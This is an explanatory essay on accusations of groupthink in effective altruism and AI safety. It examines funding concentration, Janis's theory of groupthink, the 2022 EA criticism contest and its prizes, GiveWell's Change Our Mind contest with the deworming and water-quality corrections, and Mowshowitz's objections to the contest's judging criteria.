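# Criticism contests and adversarial collaborations as answers to the charge of groupthink in AI safety

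## The charge of groupthink and how organised criticism might answer it

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. It began in the late 2000s among a few Oxford philosophers and a new kind of charity evaluator. Its early advice was to pay for mosquito nets and vitamin A supplements, and to choose a career by how much good the work or the salary could do. Over the following decade, a growing part of the movement turned to dangers that might end human history, above all advanced artificial intelligence. AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes, developed partly within EA, which supplied much of its early money and many of its people.

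Critics have long accused both communities of groupthink, meaning roughly that people who like and depend on one another stop testing what they agree on. From 2022 on, several projects in and around the movement paid people to disagree. A contest rewarded criticism of EA, foundations offered prizes to anyone who could change their minds about AI risk, and two forecasting studies set specialists who worry about AI against sceptical forecasters. Whether these projects changed anyone's beliefs or mainly gave the movement something to show its critics depends a good deal on what the critics had alleged.

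### Shared money, shared people

*Inside effective altruism* (MIT Technology Review, 2022) traces EA to moral philosophy, particularly Peter Singer's utilitarianism and Nick Bostrom's work on threats to humanity, to Silicon Valley's fashion for evidence-based giving, and to early research on the long-term effects of AI at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. Concern about AI was therefore present from the start. It became central with longtermism, the view that the interests of people not yet born weigh so heavily that preventing extinction should be among anyone's top priorities. The philosopher Alice Crary (2023), a critic of the movement, described in *Radical Philosophy* how a modestly funded Oxford enterprise had come to direct more than $400 million a year, with tens of billions pledged, while a conspicuous part of it, much of it at Oxford's Future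 of Humanity Institute, adopted longtermism.

Funding for AI safety came from a small number of donors. Open Philanthropy, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, since renamed Coefficient Giving, became the largest funder of AI safety work linked to EA. Using its grants database as of 1 December 2021, Cremer and Kemp (2021) counted $196 million for potential risks from AI in *Democratising Risk*, noting that not all of it concerned existential risk. By October 2022 MIT Technology Review put the sum at $260 million. The two counts may not be exactly comparable, but the total clearly rose. Open Philanthropy had also given over $14 million to the Future of Humanity Institute and $55 million to establish the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank. Other donors recur across institutions. The Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn gave to MIRI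 and co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. The crypto billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments by June 2022, some of them for AI alignment, before his exchange collapsed that autumn.

People came to AI safety and to the rest of effective altruism (EA) through the same channels. The careers service 80,000 Hours advised young effective altruists on where to work, and the movement's online forum carried arguments about both malaria and machine intelligence. If the same few foundations pay for work on both, and newcomers learn what matters in the same places, then an accusation about how EA forms its opinions also applies to how AI safety came to think AI so dangerous. The accusation is weaker against a researcher whose salary comes from elsewhere and who never reads the forum, because that researcher may reach the same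 conclusion about AI for reasons unrelated to EA.

### What the critics alleged

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp both worked at institutes that studied existential risk when they published *Democratising Risk* in December 2021, Cremer at the Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They argued that one outlook, which they named the techno-utopian approach, dominated the academic study of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of humanity's prospects. On this outlook, a technologically mature future could contain enormous value, failing to reach it would itself be an existential catastrophe, and people alive now have an overwhelming duty to prevent that failure. Cremer and Kemp thought this view was rare. They cited a survey in which 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family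 of theories that includes utilitarianism, and reasoned that total utilitarians must be fewer still.

Cremer and Kemp then connected the narrowness of the view to the narrowness of the field. Most of its researchers worked in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and billionaires and millionaires supplied a disproportionate share of its funds and often sat on advisory boards. The complaint was partly about fairness, since people who will bear a risk ought to have a say in it, and partly about accuracy. They relied on modelling by Hong and Page in which a diverse group of problem-solvers does better than a more uniform one, even when its members are individually less accurate. By that argument, a uniform field will be wrong more often.

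They suggested one mistake that uniformity might have caused, but did not prove the link. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* ranks AI as the largest contributor to existential risk over the next hundred years, but they objected that it recommends research into aligned AI instead of delaying, stopping or democratically controlling the technology. They suspected that researchers who saw advanced technology as humanity's destiny would not look hard at ways of stopping it. This complaint is specific enough that later events can be evidence for or against it.

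Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, made a version of the charge from outside in October 2022, a few weeks before FTX fell. She told MIT Technology Review that it was "very strange" to conclude that doing the most good means working on artificial general intelligence. She compared the reasoning to wanting to think about a science fiction scenario instead of real people, then looking for a justification. In the same article, Kemp made the point about money more sharply than the 2021 paper had. He said that key funders "either consciously or unconsciously select for the ideas that most resonate" with what they want, and that people have to speak that language to rise. The magazine also cited a 2020 survey by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the movement's coordinating body, in which 71 per cent of the community was male and 76 per cent white.

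The most personal version of the charge is Cremer's *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), written for Vox after the FTX collapse. She reported that some effective altruists had urged her and Kemp not to publish their paper because they feared it could stop donations on which the pair's institutes depended. About a dozen others thanked her in private for speaking up, and one admitted keeping quiet for fear of being "canceled". She also described members who deferred to high-ranking figures, either because they were afraid to sound stupid or out of "epistemic modesty", the habit of giving great weight to the opinions of people who seem better informed.

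These accounts conflate three claims that need different evidence. One, that people defer too much, is about how beliefs form. Deference is often sensible, as when a newcomer trusts a virologist about viruses. It goes wrong when a thousand people agree because they all listened to the same ten, and an observer counts them as a thousand independent opinions.

The claim that people keep quiet because dissent could harm them rests on evidence that is nearly always private or anonymous. That is what one would expect if the claim were true, but it makes the evidence hard to check. *It's been a rough few months, hasn't it?*, posted on the EA Forum by unnamed insiders, argues that many readers agree with much of its criticism but stay silent to protect their careers, their access to EA spaces and their chances of further funding. It gives the same reason for its own anonymity. Messages like those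 sent to Cremer establish that some people are afraid, but not how many, because people who were afraid had more reason to write to her than people who were content. Some of the testimony is also not independent. *How democratic is effective altruism really*, an undated post by a former participant about large donors and pushback against dissent, relies on Cremer for its case on conformity.

The claim that funders select for agreement could be true even if nobody in the field feared to dissent or deferred to others. If a foundation hires and funds people who find its premises convincing, the field will lean towards those premises even if each person is sincere and argues freely. More open debate among people already in the field would do little to correct this. This version of the charge is also the hardest to tell apart from ordinary judgement, because every funder backs work that it thinks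 is good.

Some facts count against the strongest forms of the groupthink charge. Cremer and Kemp both worked at institutes inside the field while they wrote their attack on it. They thanked almost two dozen reviewers for comments on the draft, and the published paper drew 253 comments from effective altruists, by Cremer's count. When Griffes (2023) opened an EA Forum thread about the Vox article, one reply called the article's reasoning "somewhat troublesome", while another commenter found "very legitimate concerns" in it and hoped that people would act on the points of agreement as well as discuss them. Cremer would reply that there was always enough discussion. In February 2022 she had given William MacAskill, one of EA's founders, a list of reforms that included rewards for disagreeing with leaders, conflict-of-interest reporting, incentives for whistleblowing and democratic control of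 grants. She reports that the movement adopted none of them. Most of her proposals would have changed who makes decisions, and a movement can welcome criticism without changing that.

### What groupthink means

"Groupthink" has a narrower meaning in psychology than in debates about AI safety. The journalist William H. Whyte coined the word in 1952, and the Yale psychologist Irving Janis gave it its lasting meaning in his 1971 essay *Groupthink*. Janis wanted to know how President Kennedy's able advisers had approved the disastrous Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. He concluded that in a close-knit group the wish to agree can grow so strong that it overrides realistic judgement of the alternatives. He listed eight symptoms. Members share an illusion of invulnerability, explain away warnings, take the group's morality for granted and hold crude views of its opponents. They press doubters to conform,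 censor themselves and read silence as consent, and a few appoint themselves "mindguards" who keep unwelcome information from the leader.

Janis held that in groupthink proper, members absorb the group's norms without meaning to and stop having certain thoughts. He distinguished this from keeping quiet for fear of punishment. An EA researcher who hides her doubts to protect a grant is therefore not a clear case of groupthink, even though Janis counted pressure and self-censorship among its signs. A researcher who defers to others until the doubts no longer occur to her is much closer to what he described.

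Janis also reports that President Johnson's circle "domesticated" doubters about the Vietnam War. A dissenter was welcome as long as he kept his doubts from outsiders and didn't challenge the group's fundamental assumptions. Johnson would greet one of them, Bill Moyers, with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing." The group could feel open-minded for having a critic while it continued the bombing. A prize for criticism might break up a false consensus, or it might give critics a role like Moyers's.

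Janis also proposed remedies, which *Groupthink theory*, a teaching text from Regent University, summarises. Leaders should hold back their own preferences at the outset and ask every member to act as a critical evaluator. Separate groups should work on the same question in parallel. Members should test the group's ideas on trusted people outside it, outside experts should occasionally challenge the core members, and at least one person should play devil's advocate.

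The theory behind this advice has done poorly in tests. *Groupthink*, an article by the management scholar Ramon Aldag (2022) in *The Psychologist*, describes an experiment by Won-Woo Park that tested 23 of the model's predictions. Two were supported, and seven relationships were significant in the opposite direction to the one predicted. Other researchers found that cohesion made people more willing to dissent. Janis wanted to reserve the term for cases that showed practically all the symptoms, and he had in mind groups under stress in a crisis, not a movement spread over several continents. Aldag accepts the looser use of the word to mean too much agreement-seeking, as long as examples of it are not taken as proof of the whole model, and he thinks the remedies can be useful in the right setting. The charge against EA and AI safety makes sense only in this loose form, so it depends on evidence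 about deference, fear and funding rather than on whether Janis's model is correct.

### Ways to organise disagreement

The projects that began in 2022 used several devices, some of which resemble Janis's remedies. One was red teaming, which means deliberately building the strongest case against a plan or belief, whatever one's own view of it, as a devil's advocate would, but with funding for research. In *Pre-announcing a contest for critiques and red teaming*, Lizka, Joshua and Fin (2022) argued for paying critics because they expected good criticism to be in short supply relative to its value. That is plausible, since the critic bears the effort and the ill will while everyone shares the benefit. A prize can make up for the effort, but whether it can make up for the ill will depends on what the critic stands to lose. A single prize will not reassure someone who fears losing ten years of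 grants.

An adversarial collaboration is a joint project in which people who disagree jointly choose the questions, methods or evidence that should settle the dispute. They spend much of their effort looking for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's mind about a larger question. If a worried researcher and a sceptic both say that a particular result by 2030 would shift their views, they can watch for it. If they cannot identify such a result, they still learn something about their disagreement.

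A superforecaster is a generalist with a proven record of accuracy on short-run questions, such as whether a government will fall within the year. The forecasting projects set superforecasters against domain experts, people chosen for their knowledge of a field such as AI, biology or nuclear weapons. Superforecasters resemble Janis's outsiders in that their reputation does not depend on AI being dangerous. Their record covers months, not centuries, so it only indirectly supports their views on extinction. The projects began as research on forecasting, and it would take separate evidence to show that they were a reply to the charge of groupthink.

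### Five tests

Five tests help to tell an exercise that changed minds from one that mainly protected a reputation.

1. Did stated beliefs change? This takes the same people answering the same question before and after, because a poll taken only afterwards mixes the persuaded with those who agreed all along. A belief that stays put is not proof of a closed mind, since a weak argument ought to leave it where it was.

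2. Did money or decisions move? A foundation can announce a new opinion at no cost, and its grants are harder to fake. But budgets also shift when a donor loses a fortune or a technology takes off, so the timing and the stated reasons matter as much as the totals.

3. Who paid, and who judged? If Kemp is right that funders favour ideas that resonate with them, a panel of insiders will tend to reward the same ideas in the form of criticism. Insiders are also the people most likely to know which objections are new, so a friendly panel is grounds for suspicion and not a verdict.

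4. Did anyone take up the criticism that later proved right? Hindsight makes this treacherous. Aldag complains of a circular use of "groupthink" in which any bad outcome proves that the group was thinking badly, and the fall of FTX invites exactly that. Only criticism that was specific, and on record beforehand, should count. Cremer accepts this standard against herself: in May 2022 she had warned on a podcast of EA's "hunger for and blindness to power", and she later agreed with readers who found the warning too vague to pass for prophecy. Her proposal for conflict-of-interest reporting, made that February, was specific enough to check.

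5. Did people cite the exercise in public as a defence? MIT Technology Review mentioned the criticism contest and the AI prizes as signs that some EA leaders understood the need for criticism, and that was while the prizes were still new. Cremer, three months later, saw effective altruists patting themselves on the back for the contest while they left everything important as it was. Citing it proves little alone, because a movement that had really changed its mind would mention the fact too. It becomes damning when the people who cite an exercise cannot name a belief, a grant or a decision that it altered.

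## The 2022 contest for criticism of effective altruism

The earliest and broadest of these projects was a writing contest on the EA Forum, organised by Lizka Vaintrob, Fin Moorhouse and Joshua Teperowski Monrad. Vaintrob was the content specialist at CEA, the movement's coordinating body. Moorhouse was a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Teperowski Monrad was a biosecurity associate at Effective Giving, which advises large donors. Vaintrob and colleagues proposed the contest on the forum on 25 March 2022, before they had settled the rules, and asked readers what they might have missed.

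The draft said that an ideal entry would be critical, important, novel and constructive. Several commenters objected to "critical" because people who tested an idea and found that it held up would have a reason to reach a more negative conclusion than the evidence supported. Ryan Carey suggested inviting people to question EA's major premises and accepting whatever answer they reached. Another commenter feared that a demand for novelty would draw people away from the useful task of rechecking old work. The June rules allowed for both points.

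### Rules and judges

Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad (2022), in *Announcing a contest*, published the rules on 1 June and gave entrants until 1 September. Anyone could enter, under a pseudonym if they liked, by posting on the Forum or sending work through a form. Winners would receive $20,000, runners-up $5,000 and honourable mentions $1,000, and anyone who referred someone else's winning entry could earn 5 per cent of the prize. The organisers said they might also pay $100,000 for outstanding work that looked likely to cause "a very significant course adjustment" in EA. The regranting programme of Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund supplied the money, and CEA handled the logistics.

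The judges were to ask of each entry, "to what extent did this cause me to change my mind about something important?" A judge who became much more or less confident of a claim would count as having changed their mind, even without switching sides. The organisers listed seven virtues that would help an entry to do this:

- It should be critical in approach, though its author could end up agreeing with the target.
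- It should deal with something important to doing the most good.
- It should be constructive, and if possible recommend a specific and realistic change.
- Its author should be open about method, expertise and confidence.
- Its author should know the existing replies to the argument.
- It should be novel, or put a familiar idea in a new way.
- It should focus on a small number of arguments and targets.

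Entries did not have to meet all seven criteria. The organisers suggested formats including red teaming, adversarial collaboration, and the "minimal-trust investigation", in which a writer sets aside expert judgement and independently works through the case for a claim. Of the suggested formats, this one bears most directly on deference.

Vaintrob and colleagues gave several reasons for paying critics. A company that makes no profit eventually fails, but a charity can keep raising money without achieving its aims, so someone has to check whether it does. Much of EA's thinking, especially about the long term, was also new and untested. The organisers hoped to raise the quality of criticism as well as the amount, since careless critics mislead newcomers. They also feared that as EA grew, its habit of questioning would give way to "a culture of over-deference". They quoted William MacAskill,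 who had told a conference that year that movements can turn into clubs with obligatory beliefs, and that this gets worse when people must hold certain beliefs to get funding. Kemp made almost the same complaint to MIT Technology Review a few months later.

The organisers wrote that the contest "isn't about making EA look open-minded or self-scrutinizing in a performative way" and that they would reward useful work even if it was unlikely to be popular. Organisers who cared only about appearances could have written the same, so the rules are better evidence of the contest's purpose, and that evidence is mixed. No judge could veto a winner. The organisers later explained that choosing winners to satisfy everyone would have favoured uncontroversial work. At least two judges would read every entry, and the panel would consult specialists on technical ones. Judges would step aside where a conflict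 of interest might affect their scores, and entrants could ask for a particular judge to do so. But the rules did not oblige any organisation to answer its critics, and the judges controlled only the prize money.

Ten of the thirteen judges at the launch worked for, or sat on the board of, an EA organisation or an institute close to one. Vaintrob, Jessica McCurdy and Nicole Ross were on CEA's staff, Owen Cotton-Barratt was on its board, and Zachary Robinson was chief of staff at Open Philanthropy. The other three were a blogger who wrote as Applied Divinity Studies, a law student who had worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and Gavin Leech, a doctoral student in AI who had founded a small research firm.

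One reader asked whether the organisers had considered judges from outside EA, since the most valuable critics would probably not share its style of argument. Moorhouse replied that insiders on the panel would show that EA's main organisations took the exercise seriously, and that people with a lot of context were best placed to spot underrated critiques. Applied Divinity Studies added that an entry which effective altruists could not understand was unlikely to improve EA. The case for insiders is good if the aim is to correct errors that organisations would be glad to correct, but poor if the whole group shares a mistake, because its members will then be slow to see merit in an entry that exposes it. Michael Nielsen, who later won a prize, remarked that a second panel of people strongly opposed to EA would be amusing, and that he wouldn't be surprised if it reached different conclusions.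 One judge, who described their views as non-consequentialist and leftist, later quoted him and said that they would probably have framed the contest differently, to attract kinds of critique that were missing. A second panel would have been an inexpensive way to find out how much the choice of judges mattered.

### Entries and prizes

The organisers received 341 entries. They disqualified about 45, mostly because the authors had written them before the March cut-off, and about 60 became finalists. Ross left the panel after the launch, and Aaron Gertler and Bruce Tsai joined it to help with the volume. The judges cast nearly 800 votes, fewer than two and a half per entry on average, and Leech and Tsai together cast more than a quarter of them. Winners of the larger prizes had at least four votes each, but some honourable mentions had only two, and the organisers warned readers not to treat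 a prize as an endorsement.

The contest awarded $120,000 to 31 entries. Alex Bates received $25,000 for a pair of posts, and Jennifer Lin and Lukas Gloor received $20,000 each. Seven entries won second prizes of $5,000, and twenty received honourable mentions of $1,000. These awards account for the full $120,000, so nobody won the extra $100,000 offered for changing EA's course.

The organisers had never promised to award the prize, and perhaps no entry was good enough. But it had an odd condition. The judges had to believe both that an entry was right and that the movement would act on it, so a strong criticism that effective altruists were likely to ignore would not have qualified.

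Of the winning entries that the organisers described, only Lin's and Haydn Belfield's were mainly about AI, and together they earned $25,000. The critics wrote far more about global health, animal charities, moral philosophy and the movement's own culture.

### What the winners argued

Bates, who wrote as "Froolow" and called himself a relative outsider, rebuilt the model that the charity evaluator GiveWell uses to recommend charities. The model estimates how much good a donation does through, say, malaria nets or vitamin A supplements. Bates found minor errors and a confusing structure, but his main complaint was that GiveWell used a single best guess for each input and didn't calculate how uncertain the result was. Health economists have standard tools for this, and his second post explained how effective altruists could use them. An outside reviewer called the replication a gift to GiveWell.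 The judges' main reservation was that his findings didn't clearly require GiveWell to change any of its recommendations, and some thought he overstated the problem by classing the missing analysis as an "extremely severe" error.

Lin reviewed a forecast that many AI safety researchers relied on. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy had estimated when transformative AI might arrive by using biological benchmarks, or "anchors", for the computation needed to train it. One anchor was all the computation in the evolutionary history of animals. It serves as an upper bound because engineers should need no more computation than evolution used to produce intelligence by blind trial and error. Lin replied that the bound holds only if engineers can define a set of possible architectures that contains one capable of general intelligence and that a computer can search efficiently, which nobody knows how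 to do. She also gave reasons to doubt that the architectures of 2022 would scale to general intelligence.

The judges thought Lin had challenged central assumptions rather than details. They objected that she explained why Cotra's argument need not convince anyone, but said little about what decision-makers should believe in the meantime. One reader pointed out that Lin's technical argument covered only feedforward networks, a simple type of neural network without memory, although the systems that worried people used other designs. Lin agreed that she had not shown that those designs could not scale. She had wanted to rebut the idea that a theorem about what feedforward networks can represent is evidence that deep learning will lead to transformative AI. Another reader searched Cotra's report for the theorem and found no mention of it. Lin's point about evolution is therefore the stronger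 half of the review, and it weakens the upper limit of the forecast without providing another date.

Gloor's post was about population ethics, which asks how to count people who will exist only if we act in a certain way. Philosophers usually start from an axiology, a theory of which outcomes are objectively better, but Gloor started from the individual who has to decide. He argued that everyone must respect a minimal morality, which he summed up as "don't be a jerk", and that what a person does beyond that is in important ways up to them. A person can meet that standard without caring about creating happy future people, though they remain free to make it their cause. This view weakens one common argument for longtermism, that we have an overwhelming duty to bring a vast future into being. The judges admired the post's ambition but found it very abstract and at times speculative. They still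 gave a top prize to a challenge to effective altruism's moral foundations, which counts against any claim that the contest would reward only improvements to quantitative analysis.

Belfield won $5,000 for *Are you really in a race?*, which draws a warning from the history of nuclear weapons. The physicist Leo Szilárd pressed for an American atomic bomb because he feared a German one, and Daniel Ellsberg worked on American war plans while believing the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. But Germany had no bomb programme of comparable size, and the United States was ahead in missiles. Belfield worried that well-meaning people in AI would likewise convince themselves they were racing a dangerous opponent, and would speed up a race by trying to win it. The judges thought many people should take this warning more seriously, but they found his advice vague and were not sure how much of it the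 movement already understood.

Several winners criticised institutions that had people on the panel. Nuño Sempere estimated that $200 million of Open Philanthropy's grants for criminal justice reform had done less good than its other grants in global health and development. He won $5,000, although at least one judge thought he insinuated more about the funder's motives than he had shown. An anonymous author won the same amount for a list of failures at CEA. The organisers also paid two critics of how EA handles criticism, Zvi Mowshowitz and Michael Nielsen. Every judge had a conflict of interest over Mowshowitz's entry because he was criticising the contest.

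### The deworming correction

The clearest recorded effect came from an honourable mention. Intestinal worms infect many children in poor countries, and the pills that kill them are cheap. GiveWell valued the pills mainly because of a Kenyan trial in which treated children earned more as adults, and it assumed that this gain lasted 40 years without fading. McGuire, Dupret and Plant, of the Happier Lives Institute, a research group that evaluates charities by their effect on wellbeing, noticed that the gain shrank from one follow-up to the next in the trial's own data. The institute's *Four prize-winning posts from 2022* (2022) puts the decline at around 12 per cent a year, which would cut the total benefit by 60 per cent and push nearly all GiveWell's recommended deworming charities below its bar for funding.

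GiveWell agreed that it had given the problem too little weight but thought the critics had overstated its size. Alex Cohen, a GiveWell researcher, estimated that a correction would lower the cost-effectiveness of deworming by 10 to 30 per cent. If GiveWell had made the correction in 2019, when the latest follow-up appeared, it would have sent $2 million to $8 million less to deworming, out of $55 million. In February 2023 Joel McGuire added a note to the critique that called GiveWell's approach reasonable and replaced his own, much larger figure with GiveWell's.

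A few months later Cohen, in *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay*, reduced the estimated benefit of deworming by about 10 per cent. Much of that figure depended on judgement. GiveWell had already shrunk the income gain found in the trial from about 10 per cent to 1.4 per cent, because it doubted that a cheap pill could do so much. If the smaller gain stays constant for 40 years, its total discounted value in the model is 0.115. If the gain falls from 1.6 per cent ten years after treatment to 1.3 per cent after twenty, and keeps falling, the total is 0.093. Cohen weighted the two cases equally, which gives 0.104, about 10 per cent less than before.

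Cohen called the choice of weights "highly subjective". Of the ten other long-term studies of childhood programmes he had looked at, three suggested that effects fade, two suggested that they grow, and five gave mixed results. McGuire welcomed the change but suspected that a closer look at those studies would lead to a different answer. GiveWell still considered deworming in some places one of the most cost-effective programmes it knew of.

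In this case, a criticism from the contest changed a number on which grants depend, and anyone can check the steps. It is less clear that the contest deserves the credit, because the Happier Lives Institute might well have published the critique without a prize. It was already replicating GiveWell's work and had its own method of comparing charities to promote. The correction also concerned global health, whereas Cremer and Kemp had aimed their charge at the study of existential risk, where a comparable correction is hard to find.

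### GiveWell's own contest

In September 2022 GiveWell opened its own competition, the Change Our Mind Contest, which it said the deworming critique had inspired. GiveWell (2022) offered $20,000 for first place, smaller prizes for lower places, and $500 to each of up to fifty other entrants who met the criteria. The criteria were narrower than CEA's, since an entrant had to address one of GiveWell's cost-effectiveness analyses and propose a change that could make a material difference to the result. Michael Plant, one of the deworming critics, complained that other work by his institute would fall outside the rules. GiveWell's Isabel Arjmand answered that it wanted to keep a first contest manageable and to attract critiques likely to affect upcoming grants.

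GiveWell announced the results that December. From 49 qualifying entries, it awarded two first prizes, eight honourable mentions of $5,000 and 39 participation prizes, plus $20,000 to the Happier Lives Institute. The total was $119,500, almost exactly what the wider contest had paid out. Bates won another $5,000 for the review that had already won CEA's top prize, so adding up the winning entries from the two contests overstates the number of separate criticisms.

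Noah Haber shared the first prize for an entry about uncertainty. If twenty programmes are equally good but the evidence on ten of them is poor, estimates for those ten will scatter widely. Most of the highest estimates will therefore belong to them, and a funder who picks from the top will tend to pick overestimates. Statisticians call this the optimiser's curse. Haber wanted GiveWell to give every input a range of values, run many simulations across those ranges, and rank programmes by a cautious figure, such as the 20th percentile of the results, instead of the best guess.

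GiveWell replied in December 2023 with *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, which accepted the idea of ranges but rejected the ranking rule. GiveWell argued that it already shrinks doubtful evidence before entering it in the model, as it had with deworming, and that also using a cautious percentile would penalise the same doubt twice. It acknowledged that it could not know whose method was closer to the truth, since nobody observes the true values. It planned to publish ranges for key figures, giving the example of a malaria-net campaign in Uganda with a best guess of 18 times the value of giving people cash and a range from 7 to 27 times. It did not expect its grants to change much.

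GiveWell was slow to do even what it had agreed to do. Some time after June 2024, an anonymous Forum user asked where the full uncertainty analyses were. Cohen replied that GiveWell had not yet added ranges to its bottom-line estimates, that it should, and that he was grateful for the nudge. The delay might have been longer without this question, which no contest had paid for.

Matthew Romer and Paul Romer Present won the other first prize for *An Examination of GiveWell's Water Quality Intervention Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, which reworked the model for a programme of chlorine dispensers for drinking water and found it 23 per cent less cost-effective than GiveWell had estimated. GiveWell expected to revise its figure by very roughly 5 to 10 per cent. It declined, for instance, to include one trial whose effect looked implausibly large. GiveWell's *Lookback*, a later review of its grant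 to the programme, made the biggest revision, lowering the estimate from seven times the value of cash to five, mainly because new data suggested that fewer people in Kenya used the dispensers than GiveWell had thought.

GiveWell expected the entries to move some money between programmes, but not to add or remove any recommended charity. *GiveWell's Change Our Mind contest, cost-effectiveness, and water quality interventions* (2023), whose author had co-written a meta-analysis of safe water and child deaths, calls the contest "obviously a fantastic idea". It argues that a funder giving away tens of millions of dollars should pay good money for an improvement of even a fraction of a per cent.

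GiveWell was judging criticism of itself, which would normally be a reason for suspicion, but one of its researchers read all 49 entries and logged 100 separate suggestions, noting whether GiveWell meant to work on each. GiveWell then explained publicly which of the winners' main points it accepted and why it rejected others. The judges of the wider contest could not do this because most of the criticised work belonged to other organisations.

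### What happened to the other criticisms

Readers of the launch post had anticipated this difficulty. One asked how EA's main institutions planned to act on the critiques, since people often pointed out problems "and then nothing changes". The anonymous critic of CEA, who had not yet won a prize, suggested that the organisers later ask large organisations whether they had changed anything, and ask authors whether anyone had addressed their concerns, to find out whether the contest had led to real changes or was closer to "kabuki theater". Vaintrob and colleagues had said that they were interested in meeting the winners to turn their work into concrete changes. When they announced the results, they wrote that criticism is useful only if it leads to changes, and asked readers to report any cases in which an entry had changed their minds or actions, which was less systematic than the check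 the critic had proposed.

Sempere won an honourable mention for a second entry, which he had shared only with the organisation it criticised. The judges accepted that secrecy would lead to a better outcome, but encouraged him to report within 12 months how the organisation had responded, or to publish the critique if it had not dealt with the core claims. It is unclear whether he did either. If he did neither, outsiders cannot tell whether the organisation fixed the problems or ignored them.

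In his account of judging the contest, Leech described a more general remedy, an "EA Bug Tracker" that would keep valid criticisms visible. He had read 170 of the 341 entries and wrote that he had seen dozens of new points, but that most people made the same ones, some of which went back to 2011. The repetition may mean that EA did not respond to its critics, that critics did not read one another, or that there were only a few natural objections, which people kept finding independently. A public record of criticisms and responses would help distinguish these explanations, only the first of which supports the charge of groupthink. It is unclear whether the tracker was ever used.

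### What changed a judge's mind

The contest's own standard was whether it changed the judges' minds, and a few of them said how it had. The judge with non-consequentialist and leftist views became less convinced by Cotra's evolutionary anchor after reading Lin. Leech named two entries, neither about AI. One persuaded him that beauty might be an important kind of value and not a frivolous concern. The other, by Elizabeth Van Nostrand, argued that effective altruists were promoting vegan diets without warning people about nutritional risks. Leech, who had been vegan for ten years, concluded that the movement had got its message wrong and had plausibly done some harm, though probably not on balance. The judges gave these accounts from memory, and nobody had recorded their beliefs beforehand, so the accounts cannot show how much the contest as a whole changed the panel's views.

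Leech, one of the contest's most active judges, also put Belfield's essay among the five entries most likely to improve EA. He worried about an "information cascade" among people concerned with AI risk, in which each person believes something partly because the others do. This was an insider's version of the complaint about deference. He thought *Bad Omens in Current Community Building*, which argued that EA's recruitment methods put people off, deserved a prize and had just missed one. He said the best criticism of all never reached the panel because its author thought it would be unseemly to win.

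Leech argued that people disappointed by the winners should remember that deep criticism works slowly. In his account, a fundamental challenge does not persuade people when they read it, but it shifts their thinking slightly, so that they notice the problem the next time it comes up. After about three years they hold a different view and have forgotten the post that started it. His favourite example was a 2012 debate between staff of the careers service 80,000 Hours and some Marxists at Oxford. The Marxists complained that EA neglected systemic change and looked only where results were easy to measure. Leech thought they had the weaker case on the day, but that their complaints anticipated the two largest changes in EA's practice over the next decade.

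The example is a fair warning against judging the contest by its first few months, but it is very hard to test. If successful criticism leaves no trace, a movement that has absorbed its critics' arguments looks much the same as one that ignored them and changed for other reasons, such as new donors or new technology. The theory would be easier to check if people recorded their views at the time and later said whose argument had changed their minds. A commenter on the launch post told Leech that if EA really had moved towards its early critics, it had failed to acknowledge its mistakes to them, and that this might be one reason why some kinds of criticism were so poorly rewarded. Leech agreed, and replied that a movement is not a single agent, so no one in it decides to change course and no one is clearly responsible for giving the critics credit.

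## The objection that the contest rewarded friendly criticism, and the FTX collapse

Some critics had a more basic complaint than the lack of follow-up. They thought the organisers had asked, perhaps without noticing, for the kind of criticism that effective altruists already enjoyed. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who shares some of the movement's aims, made this argument in an essay about the contest, then entered the essay and won $1,000.

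### Mowshowitz on the rules

Mowshowitz mainly argued that EA welcomes criticism of its tactics, and mostly of its strategy too, as long as the critic accepts its framework. He illustrated this framework with a list of 21 assumptions. Several were moral, such as that utilitarianism is right, that suffering is what makes things bad, and that nobody should put their own family or neighbours ahead of strangers. Others were about method, such as concentrating on what you can measure and planning your life around your impact. A few were about the movement itself, including that it does good by recruiting people and that it should look after its reputation. He called the principle of doing whatever works "insanely great" and agreed that extinction would be extremely bad, but he strongly disagreed with 13 of the 21 assumptions and thought that effective altruists took another four too far.

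Mowshowitz gave almost no arguments for these disagreements. One reader objected that he might well have changed her mind about something if he had made the criticisms instead of pointing towards them. He answered that explaining every disagreement would have made the essay impossible to finish, and that people would have discussed nothing but the explanations. He also wrote that a full case against the framework would take a lot of work, and that the signs were strong that the judges would not reward it. Leaving it out may have been a sensible use of his time, but it means he never tested his prediction.

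Most of his essay closely examines the contest's criteria. He accepted the main test, whether an entry had changed a judge's mind, but objected that the judges would also look for the seven virtues. If the virtues help to change minds, he argued, the judges need only check whether their minds have changed. He thought that scoring the virtues as well would favour entries that look like good criticism. He compared two teachers, one who asks for a report that explains and justifies the student's view, probably in four or five pages, and one who takes marks off for the wrong font and margins.

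Mowshowitz was most suspicious of the first virtue, "critical", because the organisers used most of its description to reassure entrants that they did not have to disagree with their target. He took this as a hint that the organisers would prefer entries that examined EA and found it sound. A more mundane explanation is that they were answering readers of the March draft, who had feared that the contest would reward unfair attacks. Mowshowitz recognised that danger, but thought that an entry that changed no one's mind should not expect to win.

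Mowshowitz's complaint about the "constructive" virtue is stronger. Managers who don't want to hear about a problem often tell their staff not to raise it without a solution, and a red team's job is to find where a plan will fail, not to repair it. The organisers had written that simply pointing out a fault was fine and that suggesting an improvement was better. One judge later speculated that the more an entry attacked EA's foundations, the less likely it was to make clear recommendations, because doing either takes a lot of work and few people manage both. If that is right, a preference for recommendations puts fundamental criticism at a disadvantage even when every judge is open to it. The panel's verdict on Mowshowitz's own entry fits this pattern. The judges liked its list of assumptions as a starting point for discussion, but complained that the essay was long, convoluted and short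 on recommendations that effective altruists could act on.

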